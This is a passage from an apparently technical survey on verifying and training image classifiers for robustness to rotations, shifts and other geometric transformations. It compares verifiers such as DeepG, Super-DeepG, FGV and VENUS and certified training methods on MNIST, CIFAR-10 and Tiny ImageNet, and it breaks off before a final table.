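Several studies found a trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to transformations. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a simple artificial task. Each example has a label $y$, which is −1 or +1, and a grid of numbers. One number, $x_0$, is a strong signal with mean $y$. The other $d$ numbers are weak signals, each with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small. A shift moves the strong signal to one of $N$ positions in the grid.

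One possible classifier reads only the strong signal at its usual position. Another adds up the weak signals outside the area that the strong signal can reach. With 10,000 weak signals, $\eta = 0.02$ and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the strong signal, they reach these accuracies, in percent:

| Classifier | Unchanged example | Random shift | Worst noise, radius 0.04 | Worst noise, radius 0.004 |
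|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the strong signal | 97.7 | about 51 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| Adds up the weak signals | 97.7 | 97.7 | 2.3 | 94.5 |

Noise of 0.04 is twice $\eta$, so it changes the average of every weak signal from $0.02y$ to $-0.02y$. The sum of 10,000 weak signals then strongly favors the wrong label. This noise barely changes the strong signal, but a shift moves that signal away from the position the classifier reads.

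Tramèr and Boneh prove that, at this noise level, the average of any classifier's error rates under worst-case noise and under worst-case shifts is at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the number of positions. As $N$ grows, this bound approaches 1/2, the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer. For shifts of up to 3 whole pixels in each direction, $N$ is 49.

They also looked for a conflict on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their "max" training constructs a noisy version and a rotated and shifted version of each picture, then trains on whichever has the higher loss:

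$$\max\Big\{\max_{\delta}\,\ell(f(x+\delta),c),\;\;\max_{\kappa}\,\ell(f(g_x(\kappa)),c)\Big\}.$$

Networks trained this way usually had error rates 5 to 10 points higher than networks trained against only one of the two attacks. Robustness to one attack therefore still conflicted with robustness to the other, but far less than in the artificial task, where the conflict was nearly total.

This training never uses pictures that are both shifted and noisy, whereas the combined algorithm uses them at every step. This matters because Tramèr and Boneh also prove, for certain linear classifiers in their task, that an attack mixing noise with a shift is stronger than one that can choose either but not both. They saw the same effect in trained networks. The verifier's enclosure consists of such mixtures, so training on them matches the property being verified more closely than training on either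 change alone.

*You can't have it all* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) reports a steady trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, but its theoretical argument is weak. It uses a similar artificial task, in which a strong signal agrees with the label with probability $p$, but its transformations rearrange only the weak signals. A classifier that uses only the strong signal is right with probability $p$ under small noise and under every transformation, so at $p = 0.95$ it has both kinds of robustness. The theorem's result is most striking as $p$ approaches 1/2. In that limit, the strong signal is useless and the permitted noise can reverse all the weak ones, so no classifier is robust to the noise, whether or not it is robust to the transformations.

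Kamath's group measured how often a network keeps its answer when a picture is randomly rotated or shifted, and how often it does so under a PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, training on rotations through the full circle cut the rate under PGD attack by more than half at a noise radius of only 2/255. On MNIST, networks trained with PGD at a radius of 0.3 kept their answers less often under random rotations and shifts than networks trained at 0.1. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. As robustness to transformations improved, the average distance from a picture to the nearest point where the network changes its answer shrank, which would explain the greater sensitivity to noise.

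They also combined the two methods, training networks on CIFAR-10 first with random shifts and then with PGD at a radius of 8/255. The second stage removed the robustness to shifts that the first had produced. This seems at first to contradict the result of Balunovic's group.

Other work also suggests caution. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that adversarial training against elastic deformations, which stretch and bend an image, can protect poorly against other kinds of attack and sometimes makes a network more vulnerable to them. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) treats robustness to noise and robustness to spatial changes as two goals to balance against each other.

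### How both findings can hold

The order of training may explain much of the disagreement with Kamath and colleagues, who trained on shifts first and then on noise. If the second stage contained no shifts, the network may have lost its robustness to them through ordinary forgetting, because nothing in that stage's objective preserved it. The combined algorithm applies both changes to the same image, so every step trains the network to classify shifted images correctly.

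The amount of noise matters at least as much. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, the conflict depends on noise strong enough to reverse every weak signal. At a tenth of that radius, the classifier that adds up the weak signals is still right 94.5% of the time, and shifts don't affect it. Certification with linear constraints and narrow splits can use a small radius, but a verifier with looser bounds needs a larger one, which is closer to the level where the conflict arises.

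The studies also measure different things. The conflict papers treat robustness to noise as a goal in itself, whereas Balunovic's group used it only to obtain proofs about shifts. Augmentation may well have made their PGD-trained network less robust to pure noise, but the 2019 table would not show this because it has no column for noise. DeepG could be used to measure it, since SRI Lab's code lets the user add pixel noise of a chosen radius to the transformation being verified.

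The number of pictures proved robust can also rise while the network becomes slightly less robust. Almost half of the pictures were undecided for the augmented MNIST network, so tighter bounds on those pictures could more than make up for a loss of a few points in robustness to shifts, which the results of Tramèr and Boneh would suggest PGD training causes. The 2019 table shows no such loss. The attack broke 45.5% of the pictures for the PGD-trained network and 52% for the ordinary one, a difference of 6.5 points with a standard error of 7. With augmentation, the figures were 1% and 4%.

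The two methods could still conflict on harder data. MNIST digits have high contrast, and a network can reach 99% accuracy on them under several kinds of training. On photographs, a network's accuracy is lower to begin with, so any loss matters more, and the features that are robust to noise may differ more from those that are robust to rotation.

### Other data and larger networks

Balunovic and colleagues ran the six-way comparison only for MNIST shifts. They trained with PGD and augmentation on two other datasets, but without the other methods for comparison. One was Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, for which they report these results, in percent:

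| Transformation range | Clean accuracy | Broken by the attack | Undecided | Certified share, DeepG | Certified share, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling 20% | 91.4 | 11.2 | 18.0 | 70.8 | 19.1 |
| Rotation 10°, contrast 2%, brightness 0.01 | 87.7 | 3.6 | 25.0 | 71.4 | 0.0 |
| Scaling 3%, rotation 3°, shearing 2% | 87.2 | 3.5 | 39.9 | 56.6 | 3.5 |

The table and the earlier CIFAR-10 results show that networks trained with both methods can have certified shares between 54% and 88% on data harder than digits. The table doesn't include a network trained with augmentation alone, so it can't show how much of this comes from PGD training. The CIFAR-10 results that Yang's group obtained with both methods don't show this either, because they rely on interval bounds.

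Repeating the two-by-two comparison on CIFAR-10 would require at least four networks, all verified with linear constraints. If the rates resembled those on MNIST, about 370 images per network would give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction on the odds scale. Verifying that many images with DeepG was slow in 2019, but faster tools have since made it more practical.

Augmentation may not always be necessary for larger networks. The group trained ResNet-Tiny, a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, using PGD, and their description mentions no augmentation with rotations. With DeepG's constraints, the verifier proved the network robust to rotations of up to 2 degrees on 91.1% of the pictures, compared with 1.3% with interval bounds. The network's clean accuracy was 83.8%, and verification took an average of 528 seconds per picture. A 2-degree rotation moves even the corners of a CIFAR-10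 picture by less than a pixel, and robustness to noise may be enough for a change that small. In contrast, a 2-pixel shift on MNIST moves whole pen strokes, and PGD training without augmentation left almost half of the pictures open to attack.

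## Running the verifier and reading its result

A certification rate depends on the verifier as well as the network. In 2026, Cohen and colleagues ran several verifiers on networks that Balunovic's group had trained with PGD and augmentation in 2019, leaving the weights unchanged and using the first 100 test images. For one MNIST network and one range of rotations, the number of images proved robust varied from 0 to 98, depending on the verifier and its settings.

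### One network, several scores

This network classifies 98 of the 100 digits correctly, and the 2019 attack found no rotation of up to 30 degrees that fools it on any of them. The table shows what different verifiers could prove. Batten and colleagues reported the two VENUS results as percentages, which correspond to 89 and 91 of the 98 digits.

| Enclosure and verifier | Splits | Proved, of 100 | Seconds per picture |
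|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, FGV | 240 of 0.25° | 0 | 0.03 |
| Intervals, FGV | 24,000 of 0.0025° | 70 | 2.81 |
| Linear constraints, DeepG | 10 of 6° | 86 | 48.38 |
| Linear constraints, Super-DeepG | 10 of 6° | 86 | 0.13 |
| Linear constraints, VENUS | 10 | 89 | 37.9 |
| Piecewise linear, VENUS | 10 | 91 | 28.3 |
| Linear constraints, DeepG | 60 of 1° | 98 | 210.72 |
| Linear constraints, Super-DeepG | 60 of 1° | 98 | 0.40 |

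DeepG left 12 pictures undecided with 6-degree splits, but both DeepG and Super-DeepG proved the network robust on all 12 with 1-degree splits. The two training methods had therefore made the network robust on more pictures than the original figure of 86. For this range and these pictures, better training could only help with the two digits that the network misclassifies even without rotation.

Narrower splits can take less time. Super-DeepG took 1.14 seconds per picture with 6-degree splits, using 1,000 samples and 14,500 correction cells per split. With 1-degree splits, ten samples and about 250 cells per split were enough, so the total number of cells fell from 145,000 to about 15,000 and the time fell to 0.40 seconds. Using only ten samples with the 6-degree splits took 0.13 seconds but still left the same 12 pictures without a proof.

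Cohen's group also verified other networks from 2019. The numbers of pictures proved robust and classified correctly are both out of 100, and the times are in seconds per picture.

| Network and transformation range | Correct | Proved, DeepG | Proved, Super-DeepG | Time, DeepG | Time, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, scaling 2% | 100 | 98 | 99 | 4.25 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, shearing 2% | 100 | 98 | 100 | 4.30 | 0.07 |
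| MNIST, shifts of 1 pixel | 99 | 98 | 98 | 460.93 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 74 | 65 | 65 | 2,389.70 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1% | 79 | 69 | 75 | 248.13 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing 2% | 72 | 69 | 69 | 278.29 | 0.18 |

The last two CIFAR-10 networks appear to be the ones that Balunovic's group tested on mixtures of transformations, because the numbers of correctly classified pictures match. If so, the network that classifies 79 pictures correctly is proven robust to scaling alone on 75 of them, and to the mixture of scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness on 43. The network that classifies 72 pictures correctly is proven robust to shearing alone on 69 of them, and to shearing combined with rotation on 39.

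The times come from different machines. Super-DeepG and FGV ran on a graphics card, and DeepG on a 20-core processor. Cohen's group could not run the piecewise linear method, so they took its result from the earlier paper, where it ran on another processor. Cohen's group attribute DeepG's slowness partly to their weaker processor. On the CIFAR-10 rotations, Yang and colleagues measured 78 seconds per picture for DeepG and Cohen's group measured 2,390, with 65% certified in both cases. On MNIST with 6-degree splits, the two groups' times differ by a factor of only 2.5, so the hardware probably doesn't explain the whole gap on CIFAR-10, and the settings may have differed too. Super-DeepG is about 40 times faster than DeepG if we use Yang's time for DeepG, and more than 1,000 times faster if we use Cohen's.

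Even the smaller speedup makes more experiments practical. At 1.90 seconds per image, Super-DeepG could verify all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in about five hours, while DeepG would need nine days at the speed Yang's group measured.

### Loose enclosure or loose network bounds

A proof can fail because the enclosure contains too many images or because the verifier loses precision inside the network. Changing one part at a time separates the two causes. With ten splits on MNIST, switching from DeepG to VENUS while keeping linear constraints raised the number of proofs from 86 to 89. Adding a second line to each pixel's bounds raised it to 91. The first step doesn't completely isolate the verifier's effect, because Batten's group also constrained every pixel to stay between 0 and 1 in VENUS, which tightens the enclosure a little.

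The width of these splits is also uncertain. The paper describes the ten splits as 3 degrees wide, which would cover only half the range from −30 to 30 degrees, while Cohen's group treats them as 6 degrees wide. If 3 degrees is correct, the piecewise linear method had an easier task than DeepG.

On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 2 degrees and shearing of up to 2%, the network verifier mattered more. Batten's group cut each of the two ranges in half, which gives four splits, and reports these results:

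| Enclosure and verifier | Certified, % | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Linear constraints, DeepG | 54.2 | not given |
| Linear constraints, VENUS | 65.0 | 239.5 |
| Piecewise linear, VENUS | 66.0 | 204.9 |

The more precise network verifier accounts for about 11 of the 12 points gained, but the size of its gain is uncertain because the percentages appear to have different denominators. DeepG's 54.2% is 39 of the 72 pictures that the network classifies correctly, whereas 65.0% and 66.0% don't match any whole number of pictures out of 72. Both fit a sample of 100. If those are the original 100 test pictures, including the misclassified ones, VENUS raised the number of proofs by 26, from 39 to 65. If they are 100 correctly classified pictures, the gain is about 11 points, but the two rates come from different samples. Either way, the second line per pixel adds only one point.

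Batten's group says that difference is small because each split is narrow, so the pixel curves inside it are already nearly straight. The enclosure made a larger difference on wider ranges without splits. For a convolutional MNIST network, replacing linear constraints with piecewise linear ones raised the share of proofs from 18% to 50% for shears of up to 0.2, and from 0% to 32% for shifts of 0.15.

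### Why FGV levels off

Cohen's group also ran FGV on the CIFAR-10 network for rotations of up to 10 degrees, making the splits ten times narrower at each step:

| Width of each split | Number of splits | Proved, of 100 | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002° | 10,000 | 6 | 0.57 |
| 0.0002° | 100,000 | 19 | 5.39 |
| 0.00002° | 1 million | 23 | 44.40 |
| 0.000002° | 10 million | 23 | 443 |

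Super-DeepG proved 65 pictures robust with only 20 splits. The number of pictures FGV proved robust also levelled off for the other networks, at 24 for CIFAR-10 scaling, 23 for CIFAR-10 shearing and 70 for MNIST rotation.

In theory, FGV should eventually prove all the pictures that Super-DeepG can. As a split narrows, the pixel intervals shrink roughly in proportion to its width $w$. Each linear layer multiplies the interval widths by fixed weights, and a ReLU never widens an interval. If $m(x)$ is the smallest lead of the correct class on picture $x$, the bound that FGV computes is therefore at least

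$$m(x) - C\,w,$$

where $C$ depends on the network and the picture but not on the width of the splits. For example, if the true smallest lead is 0.5 and the computed bound is −2, the error is 2.5. Splits ten times narrower would cut it to about 0.25, which gives a positive bound and a proof. $C$ can be very large, so FGV may need extremely narrow splits, but it should succeed once $w$ falls below $m(x)/C$.

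Perhaps none of the undecided pictures happened to reach that point between the last two rows of the table. A gap in the scaling results would have to be even wider, because the count stayed at 24 while the splits became a hundred times narrower.

Cohen's group reports the plateau without giving a cause. One conjecture is that it comes from floating-point precision, the limited number of digits a computer stores for each number. FGV runs on PyTorch, which uses 32-bit numbers by default. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 0.000002 degrees moves the source point of a corner pixel by less than a millionth of a pixel, but 32-bit numbers the size of its coordinates are about a millionth apart. The two ends of such a split either round to the same number or stay a full rounding step apart, so splitting the range further no longer narrows the widest intervals. The narrowest scaling splits, at $5\times10^{-8}$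 and $5\times10^{-9}$, are also smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1.

However, rounding is a poor explanation for the MNIST results. FGV completed 70 proofs with splits of 0.0025 degrees and no more with splits ten times narrower. Even across one of the narrower splits, a corner pixel's source point moves by about 90 rounding steps, so the intervals still had room to shrink. Another possible cause is a mismatch between FGV and the software used to train these networks, such as different pixel scaling, though this is also a conjecture.

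Two tests would help find the cause. Running FGV with 64-bit numbers should raise the plateau if rounding is responsible. If FGV is given a split of zero width, which contains a single rotated picture, it should reproduce the network's ordinary scores for that picture. If it doesn't, the two programs handle the picture or the network differently.

The result also depends on the network. With splits of 0.0002 degrees, the width that Yang's group used for its main CIFAR-10 result, FGV proved only 19% for the 2019 network, compared with 38.8% for the group's own network trained with PGD and augmentation. The random choice of 100 pictures is unlikely to explain a difference of 20 points, so interval bounds can work much better on one network than on another trained by nominally the same method.

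### What to do about the pictures without a proof

For a picture without a proof, an attack and a second run with narrower splits help to find the cause:

| Attack | Narrower splits | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds an error | Cannot help | The network is wrong on a real transformed picture | Retrain |
| Finds no error | Prove more pictures | The enclosure was loose | Keep narrowing the splits, or use a tighter enclosure |
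| Finds no error | Prove no more pictures | The network's own bounds are loose, or the attack is too weak | Strengthen the attack, then try a more precise network verifier, then retrain |

The CIFAR-10 network for 10-degree rotations mostly belongs in the first row, because the attack broke 8 pictures and only one was undecided. Retraining could start with a wider augmentation range or worst-of-10 training. More pixel noise would be an odd first choice, since the network's problem is real errors on rotated pictures.

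The MNIST network for 30-degree rotations clearly fits the second row, so retraining it because of the 12 missing proofs would have wasted effort.

For the third row, the attack should come first because it takes little compute and a single error disproves robustness. It only needs to search the splits whose proof failed, since any error must lie in one of them. Suppose the network is wrong only in a window 0.06 degrees wide and the proof fails on three of 60 one-degree splits. A hundred random angles miss the window about 90% of the time if they are drawn from the whole 60 degrees, but only about 13% of the time if they are drawn from the three failed splits. A regular grid with steps of less than 0.06 degrees would always hit it.

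If a fine search still finds nothing, the next step is to try a more precise network verifier. The results with VENUS on CIFAR-10 show how much this can improve verification without retraining. When branching takes too long, the remaining option is to change the network, for instance by PGD training with a larger noise radius or by adding a loss term that keeps more ReLUs stable.

An exact verifier such as VENUS can also return a counterexample, a picture inside the enclosure that the network misclassifies. That picture may be one that no transformation produces, so a counterexample does not prove that an attack exists. Batten's group tested a small MNIST network on 50 pictures with shears of up to 0.2. With linear constraints, VENUS proved the network robust on 20% of the pictures and found counterexamples for the other 80%. With piecewise linear constraints, the figures were 26% and 74%.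 If both runs used the same pictures, at least three had a counterexample in the first run and a proof of robustness in the second, so no shear within the range could have produced those counterexamples. A counterexample is a reason to retrain only if someone finds parameters within the range for which the network misclassifies the transformed picture.

### Checks before relying on a rate

A verifier can find proofs for every correctly classified picture in a small sample and still fail on some in the full test set. If 3% of correctly classified digits had no proof, a random sample of 98 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time, so a result of 98 out of 98 is compatible with a true certified share of about 97%. Comparing two verifiers on one network is easier, because both can run on the same pictures. Narrower splits produced proofs for 12 more digits in the sample, and the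 only uncertainty from sampling is how large the gain would be on other digits.

Two rates can be compared only if they have the same denominator. Cohen's group divides by all the images tested, so its figures are certified accuracies.

Padding should match in training, in the verifier and in the pictures that the network will receive in use. The centre of rotation also needs checking. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, with pixels numbered from zero, Yang's group puts the centre at $(n-1)/2$. The formula in the Super-DeepG paper numbers pixels from one, which puts the centre at $(n+1)/2$, but it subtracts $n/2$. This may only be a notation slip, but a program that followed the formula literally would rotate the picture about a point half a pixel off centre both horizontally and vertically. At 30 degrees, this would add a shift of about 0.37 pixels, and the verifier would prove a slightly different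 property from the one intended.

Rounding can also make a proof invalid. The mathematics behind a sound verifier assumes exact numbers, so a computed lower bound of 0.0000001 might be positive only because of rounding errors. Repeating the calculation with 64-bit numbers, or requiring the bound to exceed a small safety margin, reduces this risk. Only rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step removes it. The splits also have to meet exactly, since even a tiny gap would leave some angles unproved.

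### When the network is too large

All the sound verifiers described so far calculate bounds for every layer, so they need more computation and lose more precision as the network grows. The alternatives for networks as large as those commonly used on ImageNet provide weaker guarantees.

Probabilistic certificates are the more established kind. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) developed *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing) and reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees. As with the point-cloud certificates, the guarantee covers a vote among randomly altered copies of the input, so the deployed system must also take that vote. According to Yang's group, this requires up to 10,000 runs of the network per image, whereas a network with a deterministic proof needs one.

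Many copies are necessary because the certificate depends on the true vote share, which the method can only estimate. If all $n$ copies receive the same class, the true share of that class is at least

$$\alpha^{1/n}$$

with a failure probability of $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.001$, a thousand unanimous copies guarantee a share of 99.3%, and ten thousand guarantee 99.93%. The failures can add up over a test set. If each of 10,000 certificates has a failure probability of at most 0.001, up to ten could be wrong on average. That may be acceptable for comparing classifiers but not for a safety case that rests on individual pictures.

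Another approach is to search for the smallest lead directly, without enclosing the pictures or calculating bounds for each layer. Wang and colleagues do this with GeoRobust, which treats the network as a black box. They claim it is guaranteed to find the worst combination of transformations. Any such guarantee needs a limit on how fast the network's scores can change between the points tested.

Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, estimate this limit during the search. Their method, H²V, runs a single winding line, called a Hilbert curve, through the whole range of parameters. A search over several parameters thereby becomes a search along one line with position $t$. Two points close together on the curve are also close in the range, but the distance between them can grow much faster than the distance along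 the curve. For $d$ parameters, the lead $g$ therefore satisfies a Hölder condition,

$$|g(s)-g(t)| \le H\,|s-t|^{1/d},$$

instead of the simpler Lipschitz condition. The constant $H$ determines how far the lead could fall between two tested points, and the method refines its estimate of $H$ as it goes.

If the estimate of $H$ is too low, the verifier's result may be wrong. Suppose there are two parameters, and the lead is 0.5 at two tested points 0.02 apart on the curve. The point halfway between them is 0.01 from each. With $H=2$, the lead there is at least $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.01} = 0.3$, which appears safe. But if the true constant is 8, the lower limit is −0.3, and the network may be wrong between the two points. DeepG's Lipschitz constant avoids this risk because interval arithmetic never sets it too low.

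Cohen's group therefore classes H²V as unsound and excludes it from their comparison. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search could in theory settle on a local minimum and wrongly report a network as robust. They identify conditions under which the method is provably sound, and use heuristics to reduce the risk outside those conditions. They found no incorrect results on a large set of problems from SoundnessBench, which tests verifiers for false proofs, and VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers.

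H²V's result is a proof if the stated conditions hold, and otherwise strong evidence from a method with a good record on test problems. Anyone using H²V for certification would need to check the conditions for each network and transformation range, but it handles much larger networks than DeepG or Super-DeepG has so far, including ResNet152 and vision transformers on ImageNet, as well as video classifiers.

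## The alternative of training on the verifier's own bounds

Certified training runs a fast, loose verifier on every training image and adjusts the network's weights until the verifier's bounds are tight enough for a proof. Narrower splits and sharper verifiers also find more proofs, but they leave the network unchanged.

### A loss made of bounds

Interval propagation gives each class score a lowest and a highest possible value over a set of pictures $S$. From these values, certified training assembles the least favourable list of scores, $\hat f(S)$, with the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others. The ordinary loss on this list is never below the true worst-case loss:

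$$\max_{x'\in S}\;\ell(f(x'),c)\;\le\;\ell(\hat f(S),c).$$

Suppose the correct class's score lies between 1.2 and 2.0, and the score of the only other class lies between 0.5 and 1.6. The least favourable scores are (1.2, 1.6), so the proof fails. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is $\ln(1+e^{1.6-1.2})$ on these scores, or about 0.91. With two classes, the proof succeeds exactly when this loss is below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so lowering the loss brings the picture closer to a proof.

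This loss also penalises causes of loose bounds that PGD does not detect, such as weights of 50 and −50 on two neurons that always respond identically. The neuron they feed gets a wide interval, which raises the loss, so training shrinks the weights.

Training on intervals takes less compute than PGD training because it adds only two passes through the network, while PGD adds one for every search step. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports that one epoch on a small MNIST network took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval training and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD.

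To keep training stable, the first version of the method gradually raised the noise radius from zero to its final value over hundreds of passes, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Later versions shortened this phase with better starting weights and an extra penalty term.

Training on tighter bounds makes the loss harder to minimise, according to De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. Most current methods therefore train on plain interval bounds, even when a verifier with tighter bounds checks the finished network.

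DiffAI, the certified training method in the 2019 comparison, is an early example. De Palma and colleagues describe its loss as the ordinary loss plus 0.1 times a term that falls as the guaranteed lead of the correct class grows. In the 2019 comparison, DiffAI with augmentation came second to PGD with augmentation under DeepG but was far ahead of it under interval bounds. The set $S$ used in DiffAI's training was a box of pixel noise around each shifted digit, with the same width for every pixel, although a small shift changes the pen strokes far more than the background.

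### Certified Geometric Training

In Certified Geometric Training (CGT), Yang and colleagues replaced the box of noise with the pixel intervals of the transformation. This became practical only because their verifier, FGV, is fast. It computes the intervals for a batch of 256 rotated digits in 0.003 seconds. Semantify-NN, an earlier verifier, took 33 seconds per batch, so a single pass through the 60,000 MNIST training pictures would have taken more than two hours.

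The ideal loss would mirror the proof. It would cut the range $B$ into splits $B_1,\dots,B_K$ and average the worst-case loss over all of them:

$$(1-\omega)\,\ell(f(x),c)\;+\;\frac{\omega}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(\hat f(g_x(B_k)),c\big).$$

Here $g_x(B_k)$ stands for the pixel intervals that enclose the transformed pictures, and $\omega$ is the weight of the worst-case term. For shifts of up to 2 pixels in splits of 0.1 by 0.1, this would require 1,600 interval runs per picture at every step. CGT instead samples one small piece of the range at a time:

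1. Draw parameters $\kappa$ at random from the range, once for the whole batch.
2. Transform the pictures with $\kappa$ and compute the ordinary loss.
3. Use FGV to compute pixel intervals that cover all parameters from $\kappa-\nu$ to $\kappa+\nu$.
4. Propagate the intervals through the network and compute the loss on the least favourable scores.
5. Add the two losses with their weights and change the network by a small step that lowers the sum.

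The loss at each step is therefore

$$(1-\omega)\,\ell\big(f(g_x(\kappa)),c\big)\;+\;\omega\,\ell\big(\hat f(g_x([\kappa-\nu,\,\kappa+\nu])),c\big).$$

The left-hand term is ordinary augmentation. The right-hand term trains the network to be verifiable on a small interval around the same random parameters, and over many batches these intervals cover the whole range. Training on MNIST begins with 15 passes using the ordinary loss. Over the next 50 passes, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 0.5 and $\nu$ rises from 0 to its final value.

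The final $\nu$ works best when the training interval is wider than the splits in the proof. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 2 degrees and shearing of up to 2%, certified accuracy was 45.6% with a training interval as wide as the splits. It rose to 51.0% at twice that width and 51.7% at two and a half times, then fell to 50.8% at three times. For scaling on Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 9.4% at equal width to 15.2% at five times the width and 16.5% at nine times. Clean accuracy fell at every step in both experiments. Similarly, PGD training produced the most proofs when the training radius was several times the radius in the proof.

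### Results against PGD with augmentation

Yang and colleagues compared CGT with the networks that Balunovic and colleagues had trained with PGD and augmentation in 2019, using the same architectures. FGV verified the CGT networks on all 10,000 test pictures. The figures for the older networks come from DeepG and 100 pictures. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

| Transformation range | PGD and augmentation, DeepG, 100 pictures | CGT, FGV, 10,000 pictures |
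|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| MNIST, shifts of 2 pixels | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 34.0 | 92.6 |
| MNIST, shearing, rotation, scaling and contrast of 2 (° or %), brightness 0.001 | 72.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 39.0 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 43.0 | 42.3 |

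The figures in the middle column have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, while those on the right are accurate to within about half a point. The CIFAR-10 results for rotation alone and for the four-part mixture are therefore ties. On the same 100 pictures, CGT and the older network both reached 65% for rotation, and CGT reached 49% for the mixture against the older network's 43%. The MNIST gaps are probably too large to be due to sampling error.

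From these results, Yang and colleagues conclude that training a network for certification and verifying it with a fast, loose verifier is more effective than applying a precise verifier to a network without such training. The table cannot establish this, because both the network and the verifier differ between the columns. The low figures for PGD with augmentation might come from the training or from DeepG's settings.

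The 2019 network's lower results on MNIST rotation came from the verification settings. Using splits of one degree instead of six, Cohen and colleagues proved the network robust on 98 of the 100 digits, which is above CGT's 94.2%, although on a much smaller sample.

The other gaps remain open. For the 2-pixel shifts, the 2019 attack broke only one picture and DeepG left 22 undecided, so a better verifier could raise the 77% to as much as 99%. Cohen and colleagues tested shifts of only one pixel, so this gap has not been re-examined. For the first mixture on MNIST, the attack broke no pictures, so the ceiling is 100%. The ceilings for the three CIFAR-10 networks are 66%, 68% and 76%, in the order of the table. All of these ceilings are above CGT's results, but a better verifier may not reach them, because the attack was weak and may have missed real errors on some undecided pictures.

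For rotation with shearing on CIFAR-10, it is unclear whether CGT or the 2019 network has the higher certified accuracy. CGT reaches 51.0%. Batten and colleagues reported 65.0% for the 2019 network, but this could be a percentage of all test images or only of those the network classified correctly. If it covers all test images, the 2019 network leads by 14 points. Otherwise its certified accuracy is about 47%, slightly below CGT's.

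A fair test would verify both networks on the same pictures with linear constraints and narrow splits. Cohen and colleagues ran their tool on the CGT networks, but they adjusted its splits until it matched FGV's score, so their figure of 94.3% for MNIST rotation doesn't show how many more digits the tool could have verified. At 0.40 seconds per picture, verifying both MNIST rotation networks on all 10,000 digits would take little more than two hours.

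The case for CGT is strongest for mixtures of transformations. The gap of almost 59 points for scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness is the largest in the table, and precise verifiers have made the least progress on mixtures. Super-DeepG's published experiments cover only single transformations. FGV split the range for the four-transformation mixture into 3,200 pieces and still took only 0.005 seconds per digit, compared with 155 seconds for DeepG. At those rates, all 10,000 digits take less than a minute with FGV and 18 days with DeepG.

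### The same verifier for every network

In an appendix to the CGT paper, Yang and colleagues remove one of the two differences by training networks of the same design in four ways and verifying all of them with FGV. The method labelled "intervals and augmentation" trains on interval bounds for a box of noise around each transformed image, much as DiffAI does.

| Training | MNIST shifts, certified % | MNIST, seconds per pass | CIFAR-10 rotation, certified % | CIFAR-10, seconds per pass |
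|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGT | 89.8 | 3.25 | 63.2 | 6.06 |
| Intervals and augmentation | 82.6 | 2.53 | 46.4 | 5.44 |
| PGD and augmentation | 0 | 16.6 | 38.8 | 7.48 |
| Augmentation | 0 | 1.50 | 0.04 | 5.13 |

These results show that FGV works best on networks trained for interval bounds, and that CGT takes less time than PGD. They do not rank the networks by robustness. The 2019 network trained with PGD and augmentation had a certified accuracy of 77% under DeepG for the same shifts, so a fairly robust network could still score zero under FGV.

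The zero may also depend on the width of the splits. On the 2019 network for MNIST rotation, Cohen and colleagues raised FGV's result from zero to 58% by making the splits ten times narrower. Making the splits for shifts ten times narrower in both directions would increase their number from 6,400 to 640,000. At FGV's measured speed, checking them would take about 0.9 seconds per digit, or two and a half hours for the whole test set, so the check was feasible.

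Comparing CGT with the second row should show how much it helps to shape the intervals to the transformation. On MNIST, the 7-point gain probably comes from the shape. The noise box gave every pixel an interval 0.2 wide. CGT's intervals averaged 0.04, but the widest in each picture averaged 0.33, so CGT put the uncertainty where shifts cause it.

The gain of 17 points on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. The noise box used a customary radius of 2/255, which makes every interval 0.016 wide, whereas CGT's widest interval in each picture averaged 0.0009, about 18 times narrower. Interval training with that much unnecessary noise would lose accuracy whatever the shape of the noise, and the network trained with the noise box classified 62.2% of the unrotated pictures correctly, compared with 80.5% for CGT. A noise box of a suitable size might have made the difference much smaller, but the experiment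 did not include one.

### Tiny ImageNet

Tiny ImageNet offers a comparison on a harder task. Yang and colleagues trained two networks on it with CGT, a seven-layer convolutional network called CNN7 and a larger one called WideResNet. They certified them on 10,000 pictures with FGV. Cohen and colleagues took an existing network without geometric training and verified it on 100 pictures, with both FGV and Super-DeepG. The percentages are certified accuracies except in the last row:

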